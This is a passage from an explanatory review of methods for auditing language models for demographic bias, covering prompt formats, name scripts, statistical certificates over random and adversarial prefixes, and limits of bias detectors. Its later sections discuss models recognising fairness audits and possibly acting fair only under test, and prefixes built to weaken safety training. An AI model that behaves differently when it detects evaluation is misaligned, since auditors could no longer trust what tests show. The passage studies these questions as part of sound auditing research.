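These prompts were deliberately minimal, and the models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked nearly fair on minimal prompts. The result is good evidence about five newer models in that setting, but it doesn't establish whether adding a company description would bring a gap back. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that finding a model fair in one format doesn't show that it is fair in others.

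Lending agents can show much larger differences. *MortarBench* (2026) inserted transfers from people with different names into bank statements. Seven models classified 15.7% of transfers from English names as foreign, and a far higher share of those from names in other languages. Writing Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in the Latin alphabet lowered the rate, but only to 52.9%. An audit in one script would therefore have given a misleading picture of how the models treat the same names in the other.

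### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Instead of checking a fixed list, an auditor can draw prompts at random and bound the probability of bias. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, start with a set of prompts that differ only in a group word, such as two requests to complete a sentence about a man or a woman in some profession. They then:

1. draw a random *prefix*, a piece of text that goes before every prompt in the set;
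2. collect the model's answers to all the prompts in the set;
3. use an automatic detector to label the answers, taken together, as biased or unbiased;
4. repeat this 50 times and compute a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

They use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is exact for counts of this kind. If all 50 results are unbiased, the lower limit is the probability p at which that would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving p⁵⁰ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.93, so the interval runs from 0.93 to 1. With 45 unbiased results, it runs from about 0.78 to 0.97.

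The next table compares this with the usual check on 250 prompt sets about professions, with intervals averaged over the sets. One kind of prefix consists of random words and word fragments, and the other builds on texts known to weaken models' safety training.

| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Interval, random prefixes | Interval, adversarial prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.93–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 |
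| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.80–0.96 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.60–0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.22–0.42 |

These models all scored above 99% on the fixed list, so their scores there hardly differed, but they differed clearly on the adversarial prefixes. The models are now several generations old, but the method needs only queries and works on newer ones.

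Each interval covers one prompt set, one model and one distribution of prefixes. It gives a weaker guarantee than the proofs for credit models because it bounds an average instead of covering every input. Even after 50 clean results, up to 7% of the prefixes could produce biased answers, and a prefix that a company uses every day could be among them. At 95% confidence, about 12 of 250 intervals could miss the true value.

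A good result for one distribution doesn't carry over to another, as Mistral's figures show. Neither kind of prefix resembles the text that employers add, so we can learn little about hiring from the intervals. An auditor could sample company descriptions and job advertisements instead. *Lumos* (2025) expresses the same test as a short program in which drawing the prefix is one step, so replacing the source of prefixes would be simple. Collecting a representative sample of real contexts would probably be harder.

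The count also depends on the detector, which agreed with human judgements in 76% of cases on the profession prompts. A refusal counts as unbiased, so a model can score well without being useful. In a hiring version, the detector could check whether the two candidates received the same decision. But a noisy model would fail this test even if it favoured nobody, so the auditor would also need to know how often its decisions differ by chance and which candidates the differences favour.

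### Instability and concealment

A model may look fair only on the audited prompts because its answers are unstable, or because someone has trained it to do well on those prompts. The evidence about language models points mostly to instability. Answers change even when the same prompt is repeated, and neutral rewordings change more of them.

Deliberate concealment should leave a different pattern, with smaller gaps on the exact wording of a known test than on equivalent wordings. *Seeing Is Locating* tested two commercial models for this pattern, using 500 places and several rewordings, and found that neither was less biased under the original wording.

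Models can often recognise an audit, which could in principle let them behave differently during one. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and asked an open-ended question about the purpose of the request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked all the candidates equally, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the equal ranking wasn't evidence of a hidden preference. When the researchers disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality, the models mentioned fairness only 2% of the time and still showed no detectable preference for any group.

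The gaps that Karvonen and Marks found are too consistent to be noise, since they nearly always favoured the same groups. But they could arise without the models concealing bias, because training may have corrected the answers to simple, test-like prompts without changing the responses to richer ones. The researchers caution that when a model knows it is being tested, it is hard to tell from its behaviour alone whether it is fair or only acting fair for the test.

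Access to the model's internals may help with this. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) compares a model's mortgage approvals for Black and White names at each credit score level, then examines its internal representations. In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks found that models with more internal features related to race or sex on simple prompts tended to show larger gaps on realistic prompts. They had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.
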